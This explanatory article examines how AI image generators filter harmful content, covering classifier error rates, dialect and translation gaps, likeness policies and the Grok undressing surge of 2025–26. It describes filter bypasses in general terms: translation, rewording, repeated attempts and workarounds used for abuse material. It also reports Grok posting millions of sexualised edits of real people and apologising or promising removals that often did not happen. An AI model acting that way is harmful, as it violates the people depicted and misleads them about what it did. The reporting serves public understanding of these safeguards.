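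The researchers also report that, in a separate check, the list recognised 99.8% of the prompts about political figures. That is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 17.8%, since a prompt that the list blocks cannot produce a picture. I therefore put little weight on the list's exact figures. The contrast between the two image classifiers is much larger and doesn't depend on them.

The test contained only forbidden prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) ran the same prompt classifier on 2,216 prompts from this collection and on 2,400 harmless ones adapted from captions of everyday photographs. It flagged 71.6% of the risky prompts and 15.6% of the harmless ones. A consumer product that blocked that many ordinary requests would be very annoying to use.

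### Gaps in the training examples

For a long time, developers prioritized sexual content when they collected training examples for classifiers. Zhang and colleagues found the same priority in the training of image models. PixArt, a downloadable generator, produced explicit pornography for only 20.8% of the prompts that asked for it, but bloody pictures for 91.2%. Its developers had apparently tried to suppress pornography but not bloody pictures.

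Sexual content may also be easier for a classifier to learn. Pornographic pictures share many visual features, whereas a violent picture might show a battlefield, a car crash or a man with a bruised face. A classifier needs examples of all of these and of harmless pictures that resemble them, such as surgery, film make-up and boxing matches.

Qu and colleagues tested eight image classifiers on about 10,000 pictures in 11 categories. They used the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect. The average score was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking pictures but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. Even the best of the eight, OpenAI's GPT-4V, missed some neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos.

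Some tools catch violent pictures more often than sexual ones, and others do the reverse. In the 2026 comparison by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool caught 68.6% of violent pictures at the default threshold, more than twice its rate for sexual ones. Amazon's Rekognition caught 63.4% of the violent pictures and 70.7% of the sexual ones. Older filters neglected violence, but current ones may not, so a company has to test its own filter on each kind of harm.

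Many image classifiers were also trained on photographs, which differ from AI-made pictures in quality, style and layout. Qu and colleagues found that some classifiers trained only on photographs did worse on AI-made pictures. They made mistakes on painterly versions of violent or sexual scenes and on grids of several pictures. An image generator can produce almost any style on request, so its filter needs training on much more than photographs.

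Some harms are missing from a classifier's training examples because nobody on the development team would have thought of them. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India to collect more than 26,000 cases in which image generators produced something harmful. Participants in Nigeria objected to a picture of a cat's eye because people there associate cats with witchcraft. A classifier trained on American ideas of harm would be unlikely to give that picture a high score.

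*CuRSE-Bench* (2026) compared harmful prompts that rely on knowledge of a particular culture with a control set of harmful prompts that do not. On average across five generators, 96.3% of the culture-specific prompts got past both the prompt filter and the image filter, compared with about 88% of the control prompts. The filters therefore missed most of the harmful prompts in both sets.

### Harmless parts, harmful whole

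A picture of a well-known politician is normally harmless, and a picture of a wounded soldier may be acceptable in a history lesson. Many companies would want to block a picture of the politician with the soldier's wounds, although each part is familiar and permitted on its own.

Separate checks for violence and for the treatment of public figures can easily miss a prompt that combines the two. Suppose a product scores every prompt on both scales and blocks anything that reaches 0.5 on either. A prompt that scores 0.4 on both gets through. A single classifier could learn to catch the combination, but it would need examples of many people in many situations, and the number of possible pairings is enormous.

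Giakoumoglou and colleagues looked at pictures that got past all three of their moderation tools and found that whether a picture is hateful can depend on the scene, the symbols and any writing in it taken together. For example, the British flag is not hateful by itself, but the people judging a picture of a rally with British flags disagreed about whether the rest of the scene made it hateful. Generators also misspell or distort the writing in their pictures, which can stop a filter from reading it even if a person still can.

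Cheng and colleagues point out that an image that violates someone's privacy may look innocent to a reviewer who hasn't seen the prompt, so they gave their automated judges both the image and the prompt.

A request can also combine text with an uploaded photo. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), which introduces a filter for text and images, notes that harmful intent can depend on how the two interact.

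### When the filter and the generator disagree

A prompt filter is often a different model from the image generator, with its own encoder and training data, so the two can represent the same sentence quite differently. A harmful request can get through when the generator can interpret its wording but the filter handles it badly.

Translation is the clearest example. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), researchers translated unsafe English prompts into Chinese and gave them to two diffusion models and five newer generators based on large language models that also handle images. The diffusion models appeared safe only because they couldn't follow Chinese, while the newer generators could and produced unsafe pictures.

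Upgrading a generator can therefore make its filter less effective, even if the filter stays the same. If a generator works only in English, it matters little that its filter does too. But when the company upgrades to a generator that works in 50 languages, the same filter protects poorly against requests in the other 49.

Developers know about the problem, which *CultureGuard* (2025), a paper on text filters, attributes to the high cost of collecting labelled examples that suit each language and culture. Translating English examples is cheaper, but a literal translation can easily miss local insults, symbols and taboos. The paper describes a method that adapts English examples to eight other languages.

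Kim and colleagues found similar gaps within English. They used a language model to rewrite thousands of prompts in five dialects and compared the results from three prompt filters. The classifier that Zhang and colleagues tested flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, which is spoken in many Mexican American communities. One harmless description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English.

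OpenAI's moderation tool, by contrast, caught a smaller share of the risky prompts in Jamaican English (25.4%) than in standard English (30.0%). It also caught fewer in Bavarian than in standard German, and fewer in Egyptian Arabic than in standard written Arabic.

Unfamiliar spelling alone did not explain the differences. The researchers also tested random typing errors, adding enough to move each prompt's vector about as far as the dialect had, and the errors usually had a much smaller effect. The generator produced pictures with similar risk scores whichever dialect the prompt used, so the differences came mainly from the filters.

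The likely cause is unbalanced training data. When Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on standard English alone, its accuracy for the group it served worst was 68%. Training on equal amounts of each dialect raised that to almost 100%. A machine translated the prompts and native speakers did not check them, so real speech may produce different results. Still, the improvement shows that the problem can be fixed when suitable examples exist.

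A filter's score depends partly on how a sentence is worded, so it changes when dialect speakers write as they normally do, with no intention of getting past the filter. Someone who deliberately rewords an abusive request exploits the same weakness.

### Small error rates and large numbers

Even a filter with low error rates can produce many errors. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 5,000 are abusive. If its filter catches 95% of the abusive prompts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it misses 250 abusive prompts and wrongly flags 19,900 others.

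The filter catches 4,750 abusive prompts and misses 250. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 995,000 permitted prompts, or 19,900. In total it flags 24,650 prompts, about 81% of which are permitted.

Permitted prompts outnumber abusive ones by 199 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small percentage of them produces many false alarms. If abuse were ten times as common, about 71% of the prompts flagged by the same filter would be abusive.

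The three prompt filters that Kim and colleagues tested would do worse than this invented one in at least one respect. The table applies the filters' measured rates for standard English to the same million prompts.

| Filter | Abusive prompts missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 250 | 19,900 | 19% |
| Open-source prompt classifier | about 1,400 | about 155,000 | 2% |
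| Latent Guard, a filter from academic research | about 3,100 | about 37,700 | 5% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | about 3,500 | about 2,100 | 42% |

These are rough estimates, because prompts on a real service differ from those in the test. OpenAI's tool may also look worse than it is, since the risky prompts included company logos and cartoon characters, which a general moderation tool isn't necessarily meant to catch. Still, the comparison helps explain why a company might choose a filter that misses so much. The open-source classifier catches more than twice as many abusive prompts but produces more than 70 times as many false alarms.

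OpenAI's users make 4 billion images every week. If each came from a separate prompt and the rates in the invented example applied, the filter would miss a million abusive prompts a week. The real number could be much higher or lower, but at that scale even a very good filter will miss some.

A single user can also try more than once. Suppose that each abusive request has a 5% chance of getting through, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then:

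1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a filter stops 19 out of 20 requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% for 10 attempts, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50. Such a filter would offer little protection against someone willing to keep trying for an evening.

Real attempts are not independent. A fixed prompt filter gives the same result for the same text, so repeating a blocked prompt achieves nothing. In the extreme case, a 5% miss rate could mean that the filter always misses the same one in 20 abusive requests and always blocks the rest. The formula would then be badly wrong for someone who repeats a single request. An image classifier's results are less consistent, because the generator starts from new random noise each time and produces a different picture.

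People also learn from refusals. McDuffie found his prompt by experimenting, and the users on 4chan shared what they discovered, so their chances probably improved over time. The formula may therefore overstate how well the filter works against them.

Companies can reduce the number of attempts by suspending accounts after repeated refusals. Under the same assumption of independence, a limit of five attempts would lower the chance of success from 92% with 50 attempts to 23%. But if four out of five flags are wrong, automatic suspensions will also lock out many people who made harmless requests, such as one for Julius Caesar.

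## Why are real people harder to protect than forbidden subjects?

A filter can detect gore from the picture alone, but detecting the abuse of a real person also requires knowing who the picture shows and whether that person agreed to it, neither of which the picture can establish.

An actor might upload his own photo and ask for a film poster that shows him badly beaten. Someone who hates him could upload the same photo with the same request. The two results might be identical, and a classifier gives identical pictures identical scores, so it must block both or allow both. If 900 of every 1,000 such requests came from people with permission, blocking them all would cause 900 false alarms and allowing them all would cause 100 misses. Better training examples can't fix this, because the image doesn't show whether the person in it gave permission.

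Proof of permission has to come from somewhere else, such as a signed licence. In a post on Google's forum, *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a developer called Xerost describes building a service that puts fans into short videos with a celebrity, who had signed a licence covering AI video. Google's video model rejected the celebrity's photo before generation started, on the grounds that it contained "certain prominent individuals". Xerost asked whether Google had a process for verifying licences, and someone suggested contacting a sales representative. This is one developer's account, but the error message fits a filter that recognises famous faces and has no way to take permission into account.

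### Names, descriptions and photographs

A filter can easily check a prompt against a list of names, but someone has to decide whose names to include, and people share names, as Midjourney's block on "Trump" showed. Some products rewrite prompts to remove names. When a prompt names a private individual, the generator usually produces a stranger's face.

If a prompt produces a real person's face without naming them, only a check on the finished picture is likely to catch it. Google Cloud offers developers a "celebrity" filter, separate from those for violence and sexual content, that checks both the prompt and the image for photorealistic depictions of famous people. Such a filter can recognise only faces it has learned from earlier pictures, so it protects only people whom the company has chosen to include.

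Software can detect that an uploaded photo contains a face, estimate the person's age and compare the face with those of known celebrities. It generally cannot identify anyone else. The classifier that OpenAI used to detect children in uploads was not designed to identify who they were.

Microsoft's consent rule for Image Creator depends on the user's honesty. The company's *Frequently asked questions* tells users that they may upload pictures of people only "with their consent", and also promises that it "will not attempt to identify any faces". The software must detect faces, since Microsoft deletes uploads that contain them after 30 days and may keep others for up to 18 months. But it doesn't identify the people shown or ask their permission.

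That restraint is reasonable, because a company would need a database of nearly everyone's face to recognise any private individual. Many people would find such a database more alarming than the problem it was meant to solve. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers from using its services for facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. Even a perfect database would only supply a name, and the company would still have to ask that person about the picture.

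### OpenAI's change of course

The simplest policy is to refuse every real name. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026) bars contributors to its stock library from using the names of known people in the prompts, titles or keywords for AI-made pictures. A stock library loses little from such a rule because its customers mostly want generic pictures they can use anywhere.

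OpenAI was almost as strict with its DALL·E models, where it tried to prevent any picture of a public figure. When it released the GPT-4o image generator in March 2025, it began to allow pictures of adult public figures, with the same limits as for edited photos of other people, including bans on erotic and hateful images. It still tried to block photorealistic images of public figures under 18. Public figures could opt out of appearing at all.

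The company relaxed only some of its restrictions. The same release let users generate pictures of living politicians but blocked requests for pictures in the style of a living artist.

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the change in a blog post. In passages quoted by the programmer Willison (2025) in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, she said the company was moving from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm. She thought that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. According to BGR, she wrote that OpenAI did not want to decide which public figures were "important enough" for protection, so it let anyone its models could depict decide for themselves.

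An opt-out works only if people know about it and use it. Willison (2025), in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, wondered whether there would be "a stampede of public figures" to opt out. Two weeks later, *Uncensored, unchecked, unstoppable* (University of Technology Sydney, 2025) described large numbers of pictures of public figures and suggested that Australian politicians had either decided against opting out or didn't know they could.

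An advantage of the opt-out policy is that people who don't mind being drawn don't have to do anything. But the company assumes it has permission until someone opts out, so people who do mind have to find the form, and might have to repeat the process for every company with an image generator.

### Satire and its subjects

The best argument for allowing pictures of public figures is that people need to be able to criticise and mock them. A generator that refuses to depict any politician can't help a cartoonist or a history teacher. OpenAI cited educational, historical, satirical and political speech as reasons for its new policy.

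Some politicians use these tools. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes an advertisement from Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York, in which an AI-made Cuomo drives a subway train and washes the windows of a skyscraper. Cuomo obviously consented to this. In the same week, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, posted AI videos mocking Vice President JD Vance, who presumably did not consent. A filter that blocked the names of Cuomo and Vance would have stopped both the advertisement and the videos, although only the videos raise a question of consent.

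The people depicted, and their families, have objected most strongly to realistic video. OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making short AI videos, on 30 September 2025. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI initially let celebrities opt out of being depicted, but after a wave of inappropriate videos its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the app would depict them only if they opted in. The actor Bryan Cranston and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA pressed OpenAI to strengthen its protections further.

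Zelda Williams, the daughter of the late actor Robin Williams, called videos of her father "disgusting" and "not what he'd want" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after what it called "disrespectful depictions". It still argued that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but let their estates ask it to stop depicting them, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

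Part of this dispute concerns realism. A caricature can make a political point without persuading anyone that the event happened, so a company could allow cartoons of politicians and be much stricter about pictures that look like photographs. The case for this distinction has grown stronger as generators have improved. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 warns that the model's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing political and sexual fakes of real people.

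Besides realism, Williams also objected to strangers using her dead father as a puppet. People know he is dead, so few would mistake a new video of him for a real one. A label saying "made with AI" wouldn't address her objection to how he was used, and it would do even less for the subject of a sexual image.

### What the rules say now

The large companies now allow at least some pictures of real people and try to forbid harmful uses. OpenAI's current rules, which took effect on 20 November 2026, ban using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This wording appears to allow an obvious cartoon. The rules also ban harassment, defamation, non-consensual intimate content and political campaigning. OpenAI's instruction on photographs was stricter in July 2025, when *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to edit pictures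 of any real individual without that person's explicit consent.

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* contain no general ban on images of public figures. Gemini should not produce excessive gore, pornography, or bullying and threats against individuals. Google adds that "context matters" and that it considers educational, documentary and artistic purposes. That is sensible, but it requires judging why somebody wants a picture.

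The maker of the chatbot Grok, long known as xAI, calls itself SpaceXSI in its latest *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). The policy bans undressing real people or showing them in a sexual context. It also forbids deceptive impersonation, defamation and portraying someone in a "false light", a legal term for giving a misleading and offensive impression of a person. It otherwise allows depictions of public figures.

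Microsoft bans adult content and graphic violence in Image Creator no matter who is pictured, along with "degrading or demeaning images" that target individuals. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines*, which are among the strictest, prohibit pictures that could be used to harass or defame real people, "famous or otherwise", as well as inflammatory images of public figures and any image for a political campaign. Midjourney's definition of gore includes blood.

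Some of these rules are much easier to enforce automatically than others. A classifier can look for blood or nudity, but enforcing a rule against defamation requires determining whether what a picture implies about someone is true. Whether a picture breaks a rule against harassment often depends on what the user does with it afterwards. Midjourney warns users that a request is not necessarily allowed just because its filters accept it.

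### Fifteen public figures at a protest

In October 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested how willing companies were to depict public figures. It asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other well-known people at a protest. The Columbia Journalism Review article describes the results for five of them.

| Generator | Result |
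|---|---|
| Grok | Allowed all fifteen |
| Meta AI | Refused only Taylor Swift |
| ChatGPT, with GPT-4o | Allowed about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York |
| Gemini | Allowed realistic pictures of Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and Andrew Cuomo |
| Sora | Showed only people who had made their likeness available in the app |

Grok and Meta AI both generated images of Zohran Mamdani, who was running against Cuomo, but neither produced a good likeness. A model's ability to depict someone therefore depends partly on how well it has learned their face, so a newly prominent politician may have some temporary protection.

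Gemini had been one of the most restrictive generators in the centre's tests until Google released a new version that month. ChatGPT's mixed results are harder to explain. It may have refused some requests because the people in them had opted out, but the article doesn't say whether any of the fifteen had.

OpenAI's Sora and ChatGPT followed very different rules. Sora let users create a "cameo", a reusable likeness of themselves that other people could put in videos, and the centre found that Sora would not show a person without one. The software could therefore check for a record of permission, which ChatGPT did not have for a politician named in a prompt. OpenAI told CJR that "hyperrealistic video and audio" raised special concerns about likeness and deception. Reality Defender, a company that detects AI fakes, had nevertheless used more sophisticated methods to get past Sora's safeguards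 and make deepfakes within a day of its launch.

Attending a protest is normally harmless, so the test does not measure how often these products produced abusive pictures. A generator could allow Biden at a protest and still refuse to show him wounded. Some of the refusals may have been false alarms. But a fake picture of a politician at a protest could mislead voters, and it contains no blood or bare skin for a filter to detect. A check on who is in the picture may be the only one that could stop it.

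Anika Collier Navaroli, a Columbia journalism professor who used to work in content moderation, worried that advertisements like Cuomo's were "normalizing something that's going to be really bad when used in malicious ways". All the companies have since released newer models, so the results show how far their policies differed in late 2025, but not how they rank today.

### People who are on no list

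Most people are not famous enough to be on any company's list of protected people. Google Cloud's filters for developers have categories for celebrities and children but none for private adults. The setting that blocks all people and faces does protect private individuals, but only by blocking everyone else too.

An opt-out list wouldn't solve the problem either. To recognise a private person in an uploaded photo, the company would need a picture of them for comparison. To be protected, millions of people would have to send in photos of themselves to a company they may never have dealt with.

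Companies are making it easier to create pictures of people whom the user knows. In 2026 Google let Gemini draw on a user's photo library to make pictures of the people close to them, according to heise online's *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2*. The user has to give Google access to the library, but there is no similar step for the friends and relatives in it. Google first offered personalised images to paying subscribers and then to all eligible American users aged 13 or older, according to The Next Web's *Google makes Gemini's personalized image generation free for all US users*. Most of these pictures will be birthday cards and family jokes, so a ban on using photos of other people would be very unpopular.

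For sexual images, a company can avoid the question of consent by refusing everyone. If no user may undress anybody in a photo, the filter needs to recognise nudity but not the person. The rule also blocks adults who want such a picture of themselves, though they can take one with a camera. It is probably the best protection available to private individuals, because it works as well for them as for celebrities.

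Banning the whole subject works less well for violence, because a ban on all injuries would rule out war films, medical illustrations and Halloween costumes. It hardly works at all for ridicule, because friends often make fun of each other and a filter can't detect whether the person in the photo has agreed to the joke.

If the filters fail, the person depicted has to discover the picture and ask for its removal, and many victims will never learn that a picture exists. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) describes a removal procedure for Grok. Removal can limit how far an image spreads, but the user has already seen it and may have kept a copy. A woman suing xAI as Jane Doe over a sexualised picture that Grok made of her was "overcome with disgust" at the thought of what the user was doing with it, according to the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker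 xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Deleting the public copy would not have ended that worry.

### Demeaning a group without naming anyone

A picture can also demean real people without showing a specific person. In March 2024 Avram Piltch, an editor at Tom's Hardware, gave Microsoft's Copilot Designer the same short, neutral request several times, combining an ordinary job with the word "Jewish". The site's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* reports that almost all the results showed men with beards and black hats, many of whom looked comical or menacing. Some were playing with money. One had pointed ears and an evil grin and sat beside a monkey.

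Piltch wrote an opinion piece and didn't count his results, so we can't tell from them how often this happened. But nobody was trying to get past a filter. The request contained no insult, and the model added the stereotypes itself, probably because it had learned them from its training pictures.

Checking the prompt is little help here, because a filter meant to protect a minority can also block legitimate pictures of its members. Blocking the word "Jewish", for example, would also block pictures of Jewish weddings, holidays and historical figures. Microsoft (2026) acknowledges in its transparency note for Copilot that treating the word "gay" as potentially harmful could lead to too few legitimate pictures of gay people.

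Checking the finished picture helps with the worst cases. A good image classifier might catch the picture of the man with pointed ears and a monkey, which would be offensive anywhere. But a picture of a bearded man in a black hat is acceptable by itself, because many Orthodox Jews dress that way. It becomes a stereotype when the generator draws nearly every Jewish person like that, and a classifier that examines pictures one at a time can't detect that pattern.

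Companies therefore also try to change what the model draws. Microsoft uses specially trained models and "prompt enrichment", in which the software adds details to a user's request before generating the picture. Microsoft still warns that Copilot could, for example, show children of only one race when asked for fatherless children. Such corrections can go too far. Tom's Hardware recounts that in early 2024 Google temporarily stopped Gemini from making pictures of people after it produced a non-white Nazi soldier and a female pope.

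When OpenAI released the GPT-4o image generator, it measured the variety of people in its pictures. Given prompts that described a person without mentioning race, DALL·E 3 drew someone who appeared white 90% of the time, compared with 67% for the new model. The share of women rose from 14% to 21%. These figures don't measure how the model portrays people, so a generator could score well on variety while still drawing every group with the usual insulting props. Checking for this requires making many pictures from the same neutral prompt and comparing them.

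## What did Grok's sexualised images of real people show?

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X, and users can prompt it by mentioning that account in a post. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to undress people in photos. Grok did so and posted the results publicly. Researchers estimate that it posted millions of sexualised images within two weeks.

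Most of these Grok users asked for forbidden pictures in plain words, whereas Josh McDuffie had to experiment before Microsoft's filters accepted his violent prompt. The failure therefore lay mainly in what Grok allowed. Some users were already working around its limits in early January, and rewording became more important after xAI tightened them.

### How it began

Musk had promoted Grok as an edgier alternative to more cautious chatbots. In August 2025 xAI gave it a "spicy mode" for adult content, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. The Verge reported that Grok Imagine, xAI's tool for making pictures and videos, had produced sexual fakes of Taylor Swift without the user asking for them.

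In late 2025, X built Grok's editing tools into the social network. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that users could then alter a photo from someone else's post and share the result on the same site. Near the end of December, Grok apparently began fulfilling many more requests to alter other people's photos, according to Fortune (2026).

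On 31 December Musk posted a joke picture of himself that Grok had made in the same style, and use of the tool rose sharply. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date, about 14 times as many. On 6 January X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

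The Grok account posted an apology for sexualised pictures of young girls, but a chatbot's apology is generated text and doesn't commit the company to anything. xAI initially left the product unchanged. On 3 January Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". xAI's own rules already prohibited sexualising children, as Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) pointed out, but the product did not enforce them.

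### Direct requests

The best evidence on how people asked Grok for these images comes from AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, and about 20,000 images that Grok posted in the same week. The image requests were full of ordinary words for clothing and for removing it. AI Forensics concluded that users "did not need to circumvent the system".

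Grok also made Nazi and Islamic State propaganda for users who named those subjects openly. Bouchaud took this as a sign that xAI was not filtering prompts adequately. Even a simple list of blocked words would have stopped some of these requests.

*Grok'd*, a report by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit that investigates online abuse, examined about 1,600 abusive requests from a single hour on 7 January. More than half contained similar or repeated wording whose only purpose was to strip or degrade someone. Dozens were nearly identical, as if people had copied them from each other. CIR argued that blocking a few key phrases would have quickly reduced the abuse with little effect on other users.

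CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, which probably made their wording look more uniform than it was. CIR also acknowledged that users would eventually have found other words to get past a blocklist. But even an incomplete blocklist would have helped in this emergency.

Some users were already getting around Grok's existing limits. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to create child sexual abuse material with Grok. They also found a method of keeping non-consensual explicit posts from being deleted. People used these methods for some of the worst abuse, but the far more numerous public images did not depend on them.

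Grok's written instructions may have made the problem worse. They prohibited helping anyone who clearly intended to create child sexual abuse material, but Grok was also instructed to "assume good intent" when users asked for pictures of young women, according to Briefly's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*. Giving users the benefit of the doubt, though reasonable for many requests, is a poor default for an editor that can undress a stranger in a photo, because a mistake would harm the stranger rather than the user.

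### How many images

Four sets of researchers counted the images, and their headline figures differ greatly. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher who studies deepfakes, analysed a day of Grok's posts in early January. Bloomberg reported her results in a story that The Star also published, as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated the total from a random sample. The New York Times made its own estimate.

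| Study | Images examined | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | About 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | Images with people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Oh | Grok's posts over 24 hours | 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour, 85% of the images |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million |
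| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January, scaled up to nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |

Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample, so women in minimal attire appeared in roughly 43% of all the images. That is close to the New York Times estimate of 41%, which covered only women. CCDH included men and children and used a broader definition, counting anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothes such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid intended to look sexual.

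CCDH got its total by multiplying the share in its sample by the number of images Grok had posted, about 4.6 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the exact count as 12,995 sexualised images out of 20,000:

12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

With a random sample this large, chance would usually move the estimate by only about 30,000 in either direction. The definition of "sexualised" matters far more, because a stricter one could remove hundreds of thousands of pictures if many of them showed people in ordinary swimwear. A definition based on clothing can also miss abuse. AI Forensics gives the example of removing a Muslim woman's hijab, which she may experience as a serious violation even though the edited image shows her fully dressed.

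The New York Times called its estimate conservative. Its reporters used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The article links to OpenAI's moderation tool, which was probably the second model. If the reporters used its default setting, which missed most sexual pictures in the comparison by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, they may have overlooked many milder images.

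CCDH's estimate works out at about 11,400 sexualised images an hour and the New York Times estimate at about 8,300. Oh's figure of 6,700 is lower, even though the day she studied fell within the surge. Her percentages imply that Grok was posting about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, whereas the New York Times total implies an average of about 20,000. She may therefore have seen only part of Grok's output, in which case her hourly count is too low.

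Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, had earlier made a much lower estimate of roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. It called this estimate "conservative", according to the news site Indicator. CCDH's estimate averages 190 a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Copyleaks counted only images that appeared in the stream it observed, on the day the surge began.

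Even the lowest of the later figures is very large compared with earlier abuse. Oh found that the other five leading websites for undressing images averaged 79 new images an hour. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted that many pictures within hours, though comparing videos with still images isn't quite fair.

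#### Images of children

The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images in its sample that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000. Each image in the sample represents about 231 others, so the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error alone.

Errors in judging age could matter more. About 2% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, a group that includes some adults. Most of these people were not in minimal attire. Bouchaud checked the images by hand and found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire. That was 0.15% of the whole sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%, though the two studies used different definitions and covered different weeks. The women in Bouchaud's sample had a median apparent age of 22.5, so a filter or researcher that misjudged ages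 by a few years would often put someone on the wrong side of 18.

Musk wrote on 14 January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement doesn't contradict these counts, because they include children who were partly clothed. But the Internet Watch Foundation, a British group that finds and reports child abuse material, said people had used Grok's app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. The foundation relied on users' statements about which tool they had used.

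### Who was targeted

Most of the people in the pictures were not famous, and only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed public figures. Software identified more than 350 public figures, about a third of them politicians. Donald Trump, Musk and several footballers appeared most often, so even this group is not mainly sexualised women.

The New York Times found that people had altered photos of women including influencers, musicians, actresses and ordinary users of X. Victims ranged from performers on the subscription site OnlyFans to a deputy prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Users also targeted a Holocaust survivor and a woman an immigration agent had just killed in Minneapolis.

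Users also targeted men. CIR found 1,168 requests about women and 457 about men. It classed 98% of the requests about women as sexualised, and 66% of those about men. Requests about men more often aimed to humiliate them, sometimes with racial caricatures. Counting only sexualised images would leave out many of these.

None of the four counts measured consent. Some people surely asked Grok to edit their own pictures, as Musk's joke shows. But 95% of the posts mentioning Grok in Bouchaud's data were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original post's author. These figures include ordinary questions to the chatbot as well as image requests, so they don't prove that any particular edit was unwanted, but they do show that people usually summoned Grok publicly, under somebody else's post.

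Maddie, a 23-year-old student who gave Bloomberg only her first name, woke on New Year's Day to find that two strangers had used Grok to alter a photo of her with her boyfriend. "I felt hopeless, helpless and just disgusted," she said. Maddie and her friends reported the images to X but got no response. When she reported a different post by one of the same users, X replied that the post did not violate its rules. The altered images were still up when Bloomberg published its story.

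Other victims tried to stop Grok directly. Some argued with it in the comments, and it often replied with an apology and a promise to remove the images, but in many cases they stayed up. Mikomi, a costume performer who also posts erotica, posted that she did not consent to having her photos altered, and found that blocking the Grok account did not help. Some users treated the pictures she had chosen to publish as permission to make others. She couldn't leave X because she needed it for her work.

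An influencer known as BBJess had recently persuaded websites to take down older fakes of her when Grok users began making new ones. The abuse got worse after she criticised it on X. CIR also saw people blaming women for posting any photos of themselves, including wedding pictures and professional portraits.

Several victims later sued. The public broadcaster KQED describes a woman in Ohio who said that Grok had posted at least six altered images of her in two days, and a man in New Jersey who found two. Both reported the images to X. Another plaintiff accused her father of using Grok on childhood photos of her. She learned of the alleged images only when the police arrested him. Nobody had posted them on X, so the public counts could not have included them.

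### Who made the requests

The users who asked for images appeared to be mostly men. Bouchaud estimated their gender by running software on their profile pictures and, separately, from their first names. Both methods found that about 83% were men. Fewer than a third of the accounts had a face or a first name to judge by, and the software could easily be wrong about individuals.

CIR examined the 20 accounts that made the most requests in its data. It found at least a rough location for 16 of them, in countries including the United States, Canada, Brazil, India, Spain and Britain. Only six had joined X in 2025, though CIR had expected more of them to be new accounts that people had created to avoid being identified.

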